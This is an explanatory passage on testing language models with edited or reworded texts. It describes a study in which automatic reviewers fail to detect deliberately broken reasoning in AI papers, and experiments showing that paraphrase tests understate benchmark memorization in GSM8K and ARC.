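People can judge several properties of an edit separately. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) used this approach for edits to full papers on AI. GPT-4o-mini first listed each paper's main findings, the conclusions that supported them and the results that supported those conclusions. It then broke one of these links and changed the relevant passages. In one paper, it lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, so that the result no longer supported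 the conclusion. In another, it changed a claim to outperform certain earlier methods into a claim to outperform all existing models.

Three researchers rated 92 edited versions of 10 papers. The table shows the share of edits that met each requirement and how well the raters agreed, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Requirement | Edits that met it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
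| Correct: the edit makes the paper's reasoning unsound | 90.2% | 0.20 |
| Plausible: the edit fits the paper | 91.3% | 0.62 |
| Minimal: the edit changes nothing else | 79.4% | 0.57 |

About one edit in five was not minimal, which a single rating of overall quality could have hidden. The raters agreed least on correctness, which the test depends on most. Some disagreements were about small additions such as the word "significant", which can be a statistical claim or just emphasis. So people, too, find it hard to say when a small change in wording alters a claim.

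Dycke and Gurevych then had automatic reviewers assess the original and edited papers. For comparison, they made edits of similar size that left the reasoning intact, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving tables to the end. For every reviewer, breaking the reasoning had no significantly greater effect than these harmless edits on the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive comments or the overall score.

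The imperfect edits probably don't explain this result. If about 10% of the edits failed to make the reasoning unsound, they would weaken the average effect by only about a tenth. Edits that weren't minimal gave the reviewers something extra to react to, so they would be more likely to create a false effect than to hide a real one. Dycke and Gurevych also simulated a reviewer that mentioned each flaw and lowered its score, and their method clearly detected the difference.

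### When a full rewrite is the right test

A full rewrite makes sense when the tester wants to vary the wording itself, as in tests for memorization. Adding a few words to a published question leaves most of its wording in place, so a model that has memorized the question may still recognize it.

Even a full rewrite reveals only part of the effect of having seen a question. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K problems and compared the results with 100 problems left out of training. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording the models had seen and by 19 points on paraphrases they had not seen. Comparing the published wording with a paraphrase therefore shows only the 6-point difference. An estimated 76% of the gain carried over to paraphrases, with a wide margin of error from 50% to 113%. A small drop on paraphrases is thus weak evidence that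 a model has never seen the benchmark.

The rewrite also has to cover every part that the model may have memorized. Opoku and Banahene trained one model on ARC questions followed by the text of the correct option. Its accuracy rose by 49 points on the published questions and by 51 points when they reworded only the questions. The gain was no larger on the published questions because the reworded versions still contained the memorized option. When they reworded the options too, the gain fell to about 20 points. Lunardi and colleagues also kept the original options, so their test could not detect this kind of memorization.

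Testing whether a model has learned the general skill requires new questions. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models had up to 8% lower accuracy on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

The other main reason to rewrite a whole text is to test natural variation. People ask for the same thing in very different ways, and inserting a few words can't reproduce that range. Paraphrases by a single language model may not either, particularly if the model tidies up the language, as GPT-4o may have done in Brittlebench. Lunardi and colleagues plan to use wordings from real users, which would be a better test. Each question should also have several wordings, so that the tester can report how much the score varies and doesn't rely on a single paraphrase that may be faulty.
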